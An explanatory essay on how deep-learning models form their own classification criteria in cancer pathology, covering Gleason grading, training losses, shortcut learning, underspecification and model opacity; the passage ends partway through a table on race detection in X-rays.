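# Deep learning that forms its own classification criteria in cancer medicine, and the problem of checking them

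## Cancer classification and deep learning: the background

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer model, usually a large neural network, learns from examples to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a diagnosis. Much of cancer medicine consists of looking at images and sorting patients into groups, so researchers have trained such models on microscope slides, scans and patient records. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (2024), a review of the work on slides, researchers use these models to automate diagnosis, predict how patients will fare and respond to treatment, and look for new visual signs of disease. Some of these systems are already approved to assist with diagnosis.

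Classifying cancers requires a criterion, which is a rule for deciding which group a case belongs to. Traditionally, people have written these rules down, and the written rules have many faults. A deep-learning model forms its own rule during training and stores it as a very large set of numbers that a doctor cannot simply read.

### How people classify cancer

TNM, the most widely used written system for classifying cancer, records how far a cancer has spread. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) has maintained it for more than 70 years and published the ninth edition in 2025. UICC's *TNM Classification of Malignant Tumours* describes the system as a common language for treatment decisions, prognosis and research. T describes the size and extent of the main tumour, N cancer in nearby lymph nodes, and M metastasis, or spread to distant parts of the body. A doctor who writes T3N1M0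 is recording a large or invasive tumour, some affected nodes and no distant spread. For many cancers, doctors then group these combinations into five stages. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Staging* defines stage 0 as abnormal cells that have not spread to nearby tissue and stage IV as distant spread.

Grade, unlike stage, describes how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope, usually on a scale from 1 (close to normal tissue) to 4. The National Cancer Institute's *Tumor Grade* links higher grades to faster growth and spread. For some cancers, doctors use grade to help determine the stage. According to the American College of Surgeons, assigning a stage group in prostate cancer requires the grade and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood, as well as T, N and M.

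The grade in prostate cancer comes from the Gleason score, and it shows in detail how a written criterion works. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, trace it to a set of American treatment studies designed in 1966, for which Donald Gleason was the pathologist. The way a tumour grew turned out to matter more for prognosis than the number of dividing cells or the look of individual cells. Gleason's system put growth patterns with similar outcomes together, giving five numbered patterns that run from well-formed, densely packed glands to tissue with almost no glands left. The score added the number of the commonest pattern to that of the second commonest. Pathologists have since all but abandoned patterns 1 and 2, so scores now run from 6 to 10, and since 2014 they have also reported five grade groups:

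| Gleason score | Grade group |
|---|---|
| 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 (pattern 3 predominates) | 2 |
| 4 + 3 = 7 (pattern 4 predominates) | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 or 10 | 5 |

On a needle biopsy, any amount of a higher-grade pattern counts towards the Gleason score, but in a surgically removed prostate the pattern must make up at least 5% of the tumour. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders give the example of a tumour with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5. It scores 3 + 5 = 8 (grade group 4) on biopsy, but 3 + 4 = 7 (grade group 2) in the removed prostate.

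Two pathologists can follow all of this correctly and still reach different answers. In a biopsy that is 96% pattern 3, for example, the other 4% may be thin cords of cells that could pass for pattern 4 or pattern 5. If the pathologist reads them as pattern 4, the patient is in grade group 2 and may qualify for active surveillance (monitoring without immediate treatment). If the pathologist reads them as pattern 5, the patient is in grade group 4 and needs treatment. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders say such cases are part of daily practice.

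Flach, Willemse and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, collected biopsy reports on 35,258 Dutch patients from 40 laboratories. The share of cancers in the lowest grade group ranged from 19.7% in one laboratory to 44.3% in another. The spread did not shrink in the subset of reports where they could adjust for PSA, age and other differences between patients. Within a single laboratory, the share ranged from 21.6% to 67.5% between pathologists. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives typical kappa values for Gleason scores of 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists.

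A written criterion does not guarantee consistency, but it lets pathologists who disagree point to the specific feature in dispute. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) examined 87 biopsies, chosen to include difficult ones, that 23 leading experts had graded independently. The experts fell short of two-thirds agreement on 36 of them, and Egevad and colleagues sorted these by cause. In 13, the dispute was over whether glands were poorly formed or fused, or only looked that way because the blade had cut them at an angle.

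### Diagnosis, prognosis and treatment benefit

Doctors classify patients for three purposes, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A diagnosis states what disease the patient has now. A prognosis estimates the likely course of the disease. A prediction of treatment benefit concerns whether one particular treatment would change that course. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction, while cancer doctors keep the word "predictive" for treatment benefit.)

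*Predictive and prognostic biomarkers in cancer* gives standard examples of biomarkers, or measurable signs, used for prognosis and for predicting benefit from a treatment. The Oncotype DX test measures the activity of 21 genes in a breast cancer to estimate the chance that it will return. Mutations in the EGFR gene in lung cancer indicate that drugs such as erlotinib are likely to work. One marker can be used for both purposes. In a 1993 study of 704 breast cancer patients, cited in *Molecular Targeting of the Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor-2 (HER2) Genes*, women whose tumours made large amounts of the protein HER2 had 9.5 times the risk of recurrence. High HER2 also indicates that a patient may benefit from trastuzumab, a drug that blocks the protein's effects.

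Suppose a drug halves everyone's risk of recurrence, and a purely prognostic marker separates patients at 40% risk from patients at 4%. The drug lowers their risks to 20% and 2%. High-risk patients gain far more in absolute terms, but the proportional effect is the same in both groups. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* distinguishes prognostic variables, which leave the relative effect of treatment unchanged, from predictive ones, which alter it. With a predictive marker, the drug might halve the risk in patients who have the marker and do nothing for the rest. To establish that, researchers need to compare treated and untreated patients in both groups, preferably in a randomised trial. A prognosis can still guide care, as *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* points out, because patients with a good enough outlook may not need additional treatment, but it cannot show that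 a drug works better in one group than in another.

### From pixels to a score

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. For a colour image, the inputs are numbers for the red, green and blue in each pixel, which go to a first layer of nodes. Each node multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear step, for instance turning any negative total into zero. If a node receives 0.8 and 0.3 and its weights are 2 and −1, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, and it passes 1.3 to the next layer. *Biological insights and novel biomarker discovery through deep learning approaches* illustrates the design with eight inputs, two middle ("hidden") layers and a single output node. Networks for medical images often have millions of weights, but each node does the same kind of arithmetic. The last node gives a score, often between 0 and 1, and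 people choose the threshold above which a score counts as, for example, cancer.

During training, a program sets the weights by running the network on cases with labels (known answers, such as a diagnosis or the time to recurrence), measuring the error with a formula called a loss function, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Since a network that large can come close to memorising its training cases, researchers set other cases aside as test data and judge the model on those. Egevad and colleagues used a grading system whose developers had trained it on 6,682 biopsies from 976 men and then tested it on 1,961 biopsies from 218 men.

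In pathology the input is usually a whole-slide image, a digital scan of a thin section of stained tissue. One scan can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts the scan into thousands of small patches. The network processes each patch, and a further step combines the results into one score for the slide.

Before deep learning, computers measured slides, but people chose what to measure. Researchers wrote formulas for the roundness of a cell's nucleus, or for the ratio of nucleus to surrounding cell, and a simpler statistical model combined the measurements. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology* describes this approach as too rigid for the variety of real tumours. Its one clear advantage was that every part of the criterion had a name. In deep learning, nobody specifies the measurements, and the network instead learns its own features,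 which are patterns in the input that it comes to respond to through training. *Artificial Intelligence for Histology-Based Detection of Microsatellite Instability* gives the usual account, in which the first layer detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect whole objects. This account is fair in general, but it doesn't identify which patterns a particular network relies on for a particular cancer.

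In Egevad and colleagues' study, the system had the sixth-best agreement among 24 observers on the 36 biopsies that had divided the experts. But in 6 of the full 87 cases, it gave a grade that none of the 23 experts had chosen. The experts could have asked a colleague which glands decided such a grade, but the system provided only the grade itself.

### How researchers measure performance

Six measures recur in this field. The numbers in the examples are invented.

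| Measure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the model flags | It flags 90 of 100 patients with cancer: 90% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model clears | It clears 80 of 100 people without cancer: 80% |
| AUC | Chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | At 0.85, the patient whose cancer returned gets the higher score in 85 of 100 such pairs |
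| Hazard ratio | Rate at which an event occurs in one group, divided by the rate in another | At 2.0, cancer returns at twice the rate in the "high-risk" group |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and what happens | Of 200 patients given a 10% risk, about 20 relapse |
| External validation | A test of the finished model on patients from hospitals or periods that played no part in its development | AUC is 0.90 at the original hospital and 0.78 at a new one |

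Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, and lowering it to catch more cancers also causes more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 10 have cancer. A model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 9 of the 10 and also flags 198 healthy people. Anna Goldenberg, who works on a model to predict cardiac arrests at a Toronto children's hospital, says in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that clinicians mind missed cases much more than false alarms, but may stop paying attention to the system if there are too many false alarms.

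AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it measures only ranking. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the patients and the AUC unchanged, but each patient's predicted risk would be half what it should be. None of the first five measures, taken at one hospital, shows how the model will perform at another, which is why external validation is needed.

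### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

There are two broad ways to try to explain why a model gave a particular score. One is to build an interpretable model, designed so that people can read the steps from input to output directly. The other is a post hoc explanation, which comes from applying a separate method to a finished model. The most common kind of post hoc explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score.

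In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) trained an interpretable network. They had pathologists mark 1,015 images of prostate tissue with the features that justified each Gleason pattern, using the profession's own terms, and trained the network to outline those features. Its overlap with the pathologists' outlines of the Gleason patterns was 0.713, where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.691 for a network trained directly on the patterns, so interpretable output did not reduce accuracy in this case. A doctor can see that the model has marked an area as fused glands and that fused glands mean pattern 4, but cannot see how the network's learned weights lead from pixels to "fused glands".

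A post hoc explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the model's output, and an unfaithful one can still look convincing. According to *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, such explanations are not generally faithful. Mittmann and colleagues add that heat maps invite confirmation bias, because a pathologist who sees colour over a suspicious gland may assume that the model used the gland as a pathologist would.

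Some people think doctors don't need an explanation at all. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who helped build a model of breast cancer risk, told Undark that the "black box" problem is a myth, partly because methods for interpreting models exist and partly because doctors already depend on machines, such as MRI scanners, whose workings they do not understand. The Harvard physician Isaac Kohane was more worried that nobody knew how often the new models were wrong over time. Unlike an MRI scanner, which leaves the radiologist to judge the picture, a deep-learning model makes part of that judgement itself, using a criterion it formed in training. We therefore need to ask what that criterion is, whether it concerns the disease or something that merely accompanied the disease in the training data, and whether anyone can check. If nobody can, we need to ask what else could justify a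 doctor in relying on the model, such as a record of accuracy in new hospitals or a clinical trial.

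## How training produces a classification criterion

### Prediction, loss and gradient

Suppose researchers want a network to predict from a slide whether a cancer will return. For each training case, the network's arithmetic ends in a single total, the score s. A standard formula turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50% and a large positive score means nearly 100%. The label y is 1 if the cancer returned and 0 if it did not. The usual loss function for classification is cross-entropy, also called log-loss:

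loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is non-zero for any patient. If the cancer returned, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.05 when the model gave a probability of 95%, 0.69 when it gave 50%, and 3.00 when it gave 5%. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

The program then computes the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. For a weight in the last layer, the slope is (p − y) × x, where x is the number that the weight multiplies. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

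new weight = old weight − step size × (p − y) × x

If the cancer returned after the model gave a 50% chance of recurrence, a feature with a value x of 1 and a step size of 0.1 would have its weight raised by 0.05. For earlier layers, backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to calculate how the error changes with each weight. Training therefore changes both the features and their weights in the last layer.

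These formulas give weight to any pattern that goes with the label in the training data, and nothing in them refers to glands, nuclei or cancer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature's usefulness as the average of label times feature, with the label coded as +1 or −1 and each feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier trained only to reduce its loss will use any useful feature it has, so its classification criterion is whatever combination of features lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues point out that "ears" or "a tail" are no more natural to such a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

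Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues write in *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics* that deep networks can fit their training cases perfectly even when the labels are random. Testing on held-out cases from the same hospital reveals this memorising, but it does not reveal whether a network relies on a pattern that correlates with the label throughout that hospital's data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

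### One label for a whole slide

Many early systems depended on pathologists outlining every tumour region on every training slide. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-based survival prediction for multiple cancer types using histopathology images*, object that this takes experts hundreds to thousands of hours for each task and ties the learned features to patterns that pathologists already know. The alternative is to give the network one label for the whole slide, so that it learns during training which parts of the tissue matter.

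Computer scientists call this multiple instance learning. The slide is a "bag" of patches, and in the simplest version the bag is positive if at least one patch is positive, but the network isn't told which patches are positive. The network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, then combines thousands of embeddings into one. Taking the maximum matches the definition of a positive bag but makes training difficult, because the slopes for most patches vanish. A plain average can obscure a small tumour when most patches show normal tissue.

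Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the network learns. If hₖ is the embedding of patch k, the embedding z of the whole slide is:

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhⱼ))

V is a table of learned weights and w is a list of them. Together they reduce each patch's embedding to a single relevance number, and the function tanh keeps the intermediate values between −1 and 1. Taking the exponential of each relevance number and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials gives attention weights that are positive and add up to 1. If three patches have relevance numbers of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the other two share the remaining 21%.

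A final layer turns z into a probability, and the program compares it with the slide's label. The slopes then run back through the attention weights to V, w and the network that made the embeddings, so a single label adjusts both how much weight the model gives each patch and which patterns it responds to. *Active Learning Enhances Classification of Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (2023) uses this formula with cross-entropy and adds a patch-level classifier that contributes most in the early steps, when the slide-level signal is weakest. Ilse and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patches with high attention weights. These patches contributed most to z, but the weights do not identify which pattern in the tissue the model responded to.

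Wulczyn and colleagues used a simpler method. At each training step they drew up to 16 random patches from a patient's slides and averaged their features. If a share q of the patches is informative, the chance that n random patches include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 10% informative patches and 16 draws, that chance is about 19%. Because each step uses a new draw, the network is soon trained on informative tissue from nearly every patient. For the final evaluation they drew 1,024 patches per patient.

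### Training on survival times

When the label is the time until a patient dies or relapses, many labels are incomplete. A patient last seen alive three years after surgery has a survival time of more than three years, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving these patients out would bias the model towards people who died early.

The most common solution starts from the Cox model, which describes a patient's hazard, or the rate at which the event occurs at time t among those who have not yet had it:

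h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(f(x))

Here h₀ is a baseline shared by everyone and f(x) is the patient's risk score. In the original model, f is a weighted sum of variables such as age and stage. *DeepSurv* (2016) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (2025) notes that this lets variables interact in complicated ways but keeps the assumption of proportional hazards. Under that assumption, if one patient's hazard is twice another's in the first year, it is also twice the other's in the fifth.

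Training uses the Cox partial likelihood. For every death, the formula takes all the patients who were still under observation at that moment and computes the probability that the one to die would be the one who did. The loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, added up:

loss = −Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − ln Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ))]

The outer sum runs over patients i who died, and the inner sum over patients j still under observation when patient i died. The baseline h₀ cancels out, so training doesn't require estimating it.

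In an invented example with four patients, Ana dies after one year, Ben moves away after two, Carl dies after three, and Dora is alive after five. If the network gives everyone a score of 0, the probability that Ana is the one who dies at year one is 1/4, because four people were at risk. The probability for Carl at year three is 1/2, because only he and Dora remained. The product is 1/8 and the loss is 2.08. If training raises Ana's score to 2 and Carl's to 1, the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.81. Ben counts in the comparison at year one even though he later moves away. The formula uses the order of events but not the length of time between them.

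The same loss can train a network on images. In *Spatial cellular architecture predicts prognosis in glioblastoma*, a network reduces each patch of a brain tumour slide to 2,048 numbers, and a final layer trained with the Cox loss turns them into an "aggressive score". Wulczyn and colleagues calculated the Cox loss over batches of at most 128 patients instead of the whole training set. In early tests, they got better results from a version of cross-entropy that divides follow-up into four intervals. The network gives a probability for each interval. If a patient died in the second interval, the loss depends on the probability for that interval. If a patient was last seen alive during the third, it depends on the combined probability of the third and fourth.

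Survival labels contain little information compared with the images. Of the 2,446 patients in Wulczyn and colleagues' training set, 571 had died of their cancer, including only 40 of the 488 with breast cancer. With so few deaths and so many pixels, some patterns will match the outcomes by chance.

### Three degrees of novelty

People often say that a model "discovered" a way to classify cancer. This can describe any of three situations, which differ in how much people decided beforehand.

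In the most familiar kind of training, people supply established classes and the model learns a rule for assigning cases to them. The labels might be Gleason grades, or the presence of a mutation that a laboratory has confirmed. The rule may be new. A network that detects a mutation from an ordinary stained slide must rely on some visual pattern, which textbooks may not describe. Doctors who doubt the result can still order the genetic test.

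Training a model on what later happened to patients can also produce new risk groups. The model gives each patient a score, and researchers divide the scores into groups. Wulczyn and colleagues called the top quarter of scores within each cancer type high risk and the bottom quarter low risk. Only the network and the cut-off define such a group, and no laboratory test can confirm that a patient belongs in it. Researchers can check whether the groups fare differently, but only by following patients over time. Researchers also choose which outcome to train on, and a model trained on deaths from cancer may form different groups from one trained on deaths from any cause.

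Clustering leaves the most to the algorithm, which has no labels to learn from and proposes the classes itself. In k-means, a common method, researchers choose the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the patients' embeddings. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the distance between patients and their centres, so patients with similar embeddings end up together, whether the similarity comes from the tumour's biology or the scanner. Because there is no correct answer to score the clusters against, researchers need separate evidence, such as a difference in survival or in response to a drug, to show that a cluster is a useful class of disease.

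Foundation models can serve all three purposes. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on many unlabelled images and then adapt to particular tasks. Because the images in the first stage have no labels, the training program has to generate a task from the images themselves. In one widely used method, it makes two altered copies of a patch, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the network to produce similar embeddings for the two copies and different embeddings for other patches. *Combining a deep learning model with clinical data better predicts hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a liver cancer model built in these two stages. A network pretrained without labels turns each tissue square, 112 micrometres wide, into 2,048 features, and a second model uses them to calculate a risk score.

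The rule for sorting patients comes after pretraining, when someone trains a further layer on grades or survival times, or runs a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. But pretraining largely determines which features the rule can use. If the embeddings record stain colour as well as gland shape, the final layer can use either.

### A worked example: tissue and stain

This example, with invented numbers, shows how ordinary training can produce the wrong criterion without any error in the procedure. Half the patients at every hospital have a recurrence. A tissue feature matches the outcome in 80% of patients at every hospital. A staining feature matches it in 95% of patients at the training hospital, perhaps because one laboratory there handled most of the high-risk cases, but in only 50% elsewhere, which is no better than chance. Among patients with the same outcome, the two features are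 independent.

Code each cue as +1 if it points to recurrence and −1 if it points away. Because the cues are independent given the outcome, the score with the lowest expected cross-entropy adds up the log-odds from each. These are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 for tissue and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 for stain:

score = 1.386 × tissue + 2.944 × stain

The model predicts recurrence when the score is positive. The stain affects the score more than the tissue does (2.944 versus 1.386), so the stain decides the prediction when the two cues disagree. The model therefore always predicts what the stain indicates, and the tissue affects only the model's confidence.

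| Among 1,000 patients | Training hospital | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 760 | 400 |
| Only tissue right | 40 | 400 |
| Only stain right | 190 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a tissue-only rule | 80% | 80% |

Held-out patients from the training hospital come from the same mix as the training cases, so the model also scores 95% on them. A team that compared the two rules on this test would discard the tissue-only rule, even though it works much better at any other hospital. Audits have exposed several real shortcuts of this kind in medical models.

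When both weights are zero, the model gives every patient a 50% probability, and the average slope for each weight is proportional to the feature's usefulness, as Ilyas and colleagues define it. At the training hospital, usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for stain and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 for tissue, so the stain weight at first grows one and a half times as fast. The best tissue-only rule has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for the combined rule.

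At another hospital, the model is also badly calibrated. When the stain indicates recurrence and the tissue does not, the model predicts an 83% risk of recurrence, but the true risk there is 20%. Its AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.65, a smaller drop than in its accuracy, because the tissue still helps to rank patients who have the same stain.

More varied training data can fix this problem. If half the training patients came from the other hospitals, the stain would match the outcome in 72.5% of the pooled cases, its weight would drop to 0.969, and the tissue would determine the classification whenever the two disagreed. Kleppe and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction with real slides of bowel cancer. A model developed on 979 patients from four cohorts did better on outside patients than one developed on the same number from a single cohort. Pooling helps only if the link between stain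 and outcome differs among the pooled hospitals.

In this example the model relies on the stain because it predicts better at the training hospital. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a perfect cue is available. They generated artificial cases with 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 cases classified all of them correctly, then scored below 40% on new cases in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

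The model relied on the shortcut because of how training selects among rules that all fit the data. Earlier researchers had shown that training of this kind tends towards the rule that separates the two classes with the smallest weights. Puli and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, that rule depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue. A large cue needs only a small weight, so the model used the shortcut and classified the cases where it failed by memorising their noise. Changing the loss so that it rises again once a score becomes too confident reduced the problem. A hospital's stain colours the whole image, so stains plausibly have a similar advantage over small details of tissue, though this experiment cannot show it.

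### Equal scores, different criteria

Several rules may reduce the loss equally well, in which case the loss does not determine which one the model learns. Suppose the tissue and stain cues always agree at the training hospital, and the loss is lowest when their weights add up to 3. Weights of 2 and 1 then give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 2 for every patient at that hospital, including held-out patients. Because the cues are always equal, each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training. If the random starting weights are 0.5 for tissue and −0.5 for stain, training ends at 2 for tissue and 1 for stain, and predictions will follow the tissue cue when the two cues disagree at another hospital. If the starting weights are swapped, predictions will follow the stain cue.

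D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from the problem in the first stain example, where the shortcut improves the score and every well-trained model will have the same fault. With underspecification, a sound model may be just as accurate as the others, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

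Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting weights at fine-tuning, the stage when developers adapt a pretrained network to its task. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' AUCs varied more than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

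A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied between models more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the variation for the other three types tested. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The experiments did not involve cancer slides, but they show that a good result on a standard test need not carry over to a second model built in exactly the same way, which matters whenever a developer retrains a product.

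Before modern deep learning, Breiman (2001) described how different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A researcher who wants the best formula using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 possible sets to choose from. Many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest, but each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

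Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers could not tell which of several equally good models generated the data. Likewise, when a cancer model is accurate, researchers can conclude that its criterion is one of those that work on the test data, but not that the disease follows that criterion.

Breiman's partial remedy was to combine many competing models, which makes the result more stable and often more accurate. Wulczyn and colleagues similarly used the median prediction of 50 saved versions of their networks. But the criterion then lies in 50 sets of weights, which makes it even harder to state in words.

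### Patterns that people cannot name

A pattern that a doctor cannot recognise is not necessarily a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for this, using everyday photographs. They began with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but in ways that make a network misclassify them. Researchers had usually assumed that these errors were quirks of the network.

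In one experiment, researchers picked a new class at random for each training photograph, altered the image until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. A second network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly on a standard ten-class test, where guessing would give 10%. On a larger set of photographs, the figure was 87.9%. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6% on the same two tests. The visible content of the altered images was almost useless for learning the new labels, so the second network must have learned from patterns that people cannot see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

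Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use no predictive pattern and only exploit a blind spot in one network's weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the strange patterns are small pieces of features people do recognise, and may therefore be easier to interpret than they look. It also describes patterns that predict the label only because of an artefact in the dataset.

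That last group is the difficulty for medicine, because the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues cannot separate it from the rest. They define usefulness relative to a particular source of data, and they tested their networks on photographs from the same source. The stain in the worked example would pass such a test because its usefulness is 0.9 at the training hospital, although it is 0 elsewhere. Their result shows that a pattern can carry real information without being visible to people, but it doesn't establish whether that information concerns the disease.

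In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern may be an artefact of the process that produced or analysed the data, though people wrongly assume it must be either signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph, for instance, helps to predict where the light source is, but it is not an object in the scene. People are not misled, because they know how lenses produce flares. Nobody has an equivalent theory for most of the patterns that deep networks use. Buckner also gives the contrasting example of birds that can see colour differences in plumage that most humans cannot. Those differences are real, and human inability to see them is no evidence against them.

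Buckner suggests several ways to tell the two apart. One is to train many different kinds of model on the same data and give more credence to patterns that keep appearing. This would help rule out patterns that arise from random starting weights, but it would fail in the first stain example, because every competent model trained at that hospital would find the stain. Another is to change the thing the pattern is supposed to represent and see whether the expected effects follow. A drug that blocked the process behind a tissue pattern might lower the rate of recurrence, while restaining the slide would change the model's score but not the patient's risk. Buckner accepts that a causal test may be too strict for some sciences. It is probably too strict for prognosis, because a sign can reliably accompany an aggressive tumour without causing it, and a doctor could still use that sign if it was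 also reliable at other hospitals.

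## Why a doctor may be unable to check a learned criterion

A doctor who receives a risk score may want to know which pattern produced it and whether that pattern is related to the cancer. Several obstacles can prevent the doctor from finding out, and they need different remedies. A company can remove one obstacle by publishing its secret formula, but the doctor would still have no way to know now whether a patient's cancer will return in ten years.

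### Kinds of opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, but the definition also fits deep networks.

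Under this definition, a model can be more opaque to a doctor than to its developer, and it can become less opaque over time. The definition does not specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes a long-standing dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it before trusting its display. Barzilay takes one side of that dispute by comparing deep learning with MRI scanners.

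Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and a mismatch between calculations with very many variables and the way people reason. All three make it hard to understand how a model works. But even if every doctor could easily understand a model used in cancer medicine, the pattern it relies on may be invisible to experts, and there may not yet be a correct answer to compare with its score.

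### Millions of weights and mixed units

A hospital that has the model file can print every weight, but the criterion is spread over millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. A unit (a node, or one number in an embedding) would be easier to interpret if it responded to one thing, such as fused glands, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) lists a unit in an image network that responded to dining rooms and fire escapes, among other things. According to *Glyph* (2026), single numbers in the embeddings of clinical foundation models typically mix unrelated clinical concepts.

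An accurate result can have several explanations. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that sorts tumours into subtypes correctly may be responding to the tumour cells, the supporting tissue around them (the stroma), or immune cells that have moved in. Which of these the model responds to could matter to a doctor whose patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system.

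Researchers have mainly tried to fix this with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It learns to rebuild the original embedding from the few nonzero numbers, which tends to separate the mixed concepts. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) found single entries in the list that closely tracked the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell. Vilars and colleagues compared groups of entries with gene activity measured in the same tissue, and one group correlated with ovarian cancer cells at 0.81.

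Naming the features a model has learned is only a partial remedy. In *Histoscope*, a study of bowel tissue, pathologists judged that 82% of the features they examined showed a single pattern, and the rest did not. Vilars and colleagues could not test for fibroblasts, a common cell type in the stroma, because their gene measurements lacked the main markers for them. A list of named features also does not show how a later layer combines them into a risk score.

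### Patterns that experts cannot see

Radiologists have generally assumed that a patient's race is almost impossible to identify from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify it using chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in three collections, along with smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms and other X-rays. The labels were patients' self-reported race, and the chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients.

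| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training (Black patients) | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection (Black patients) | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
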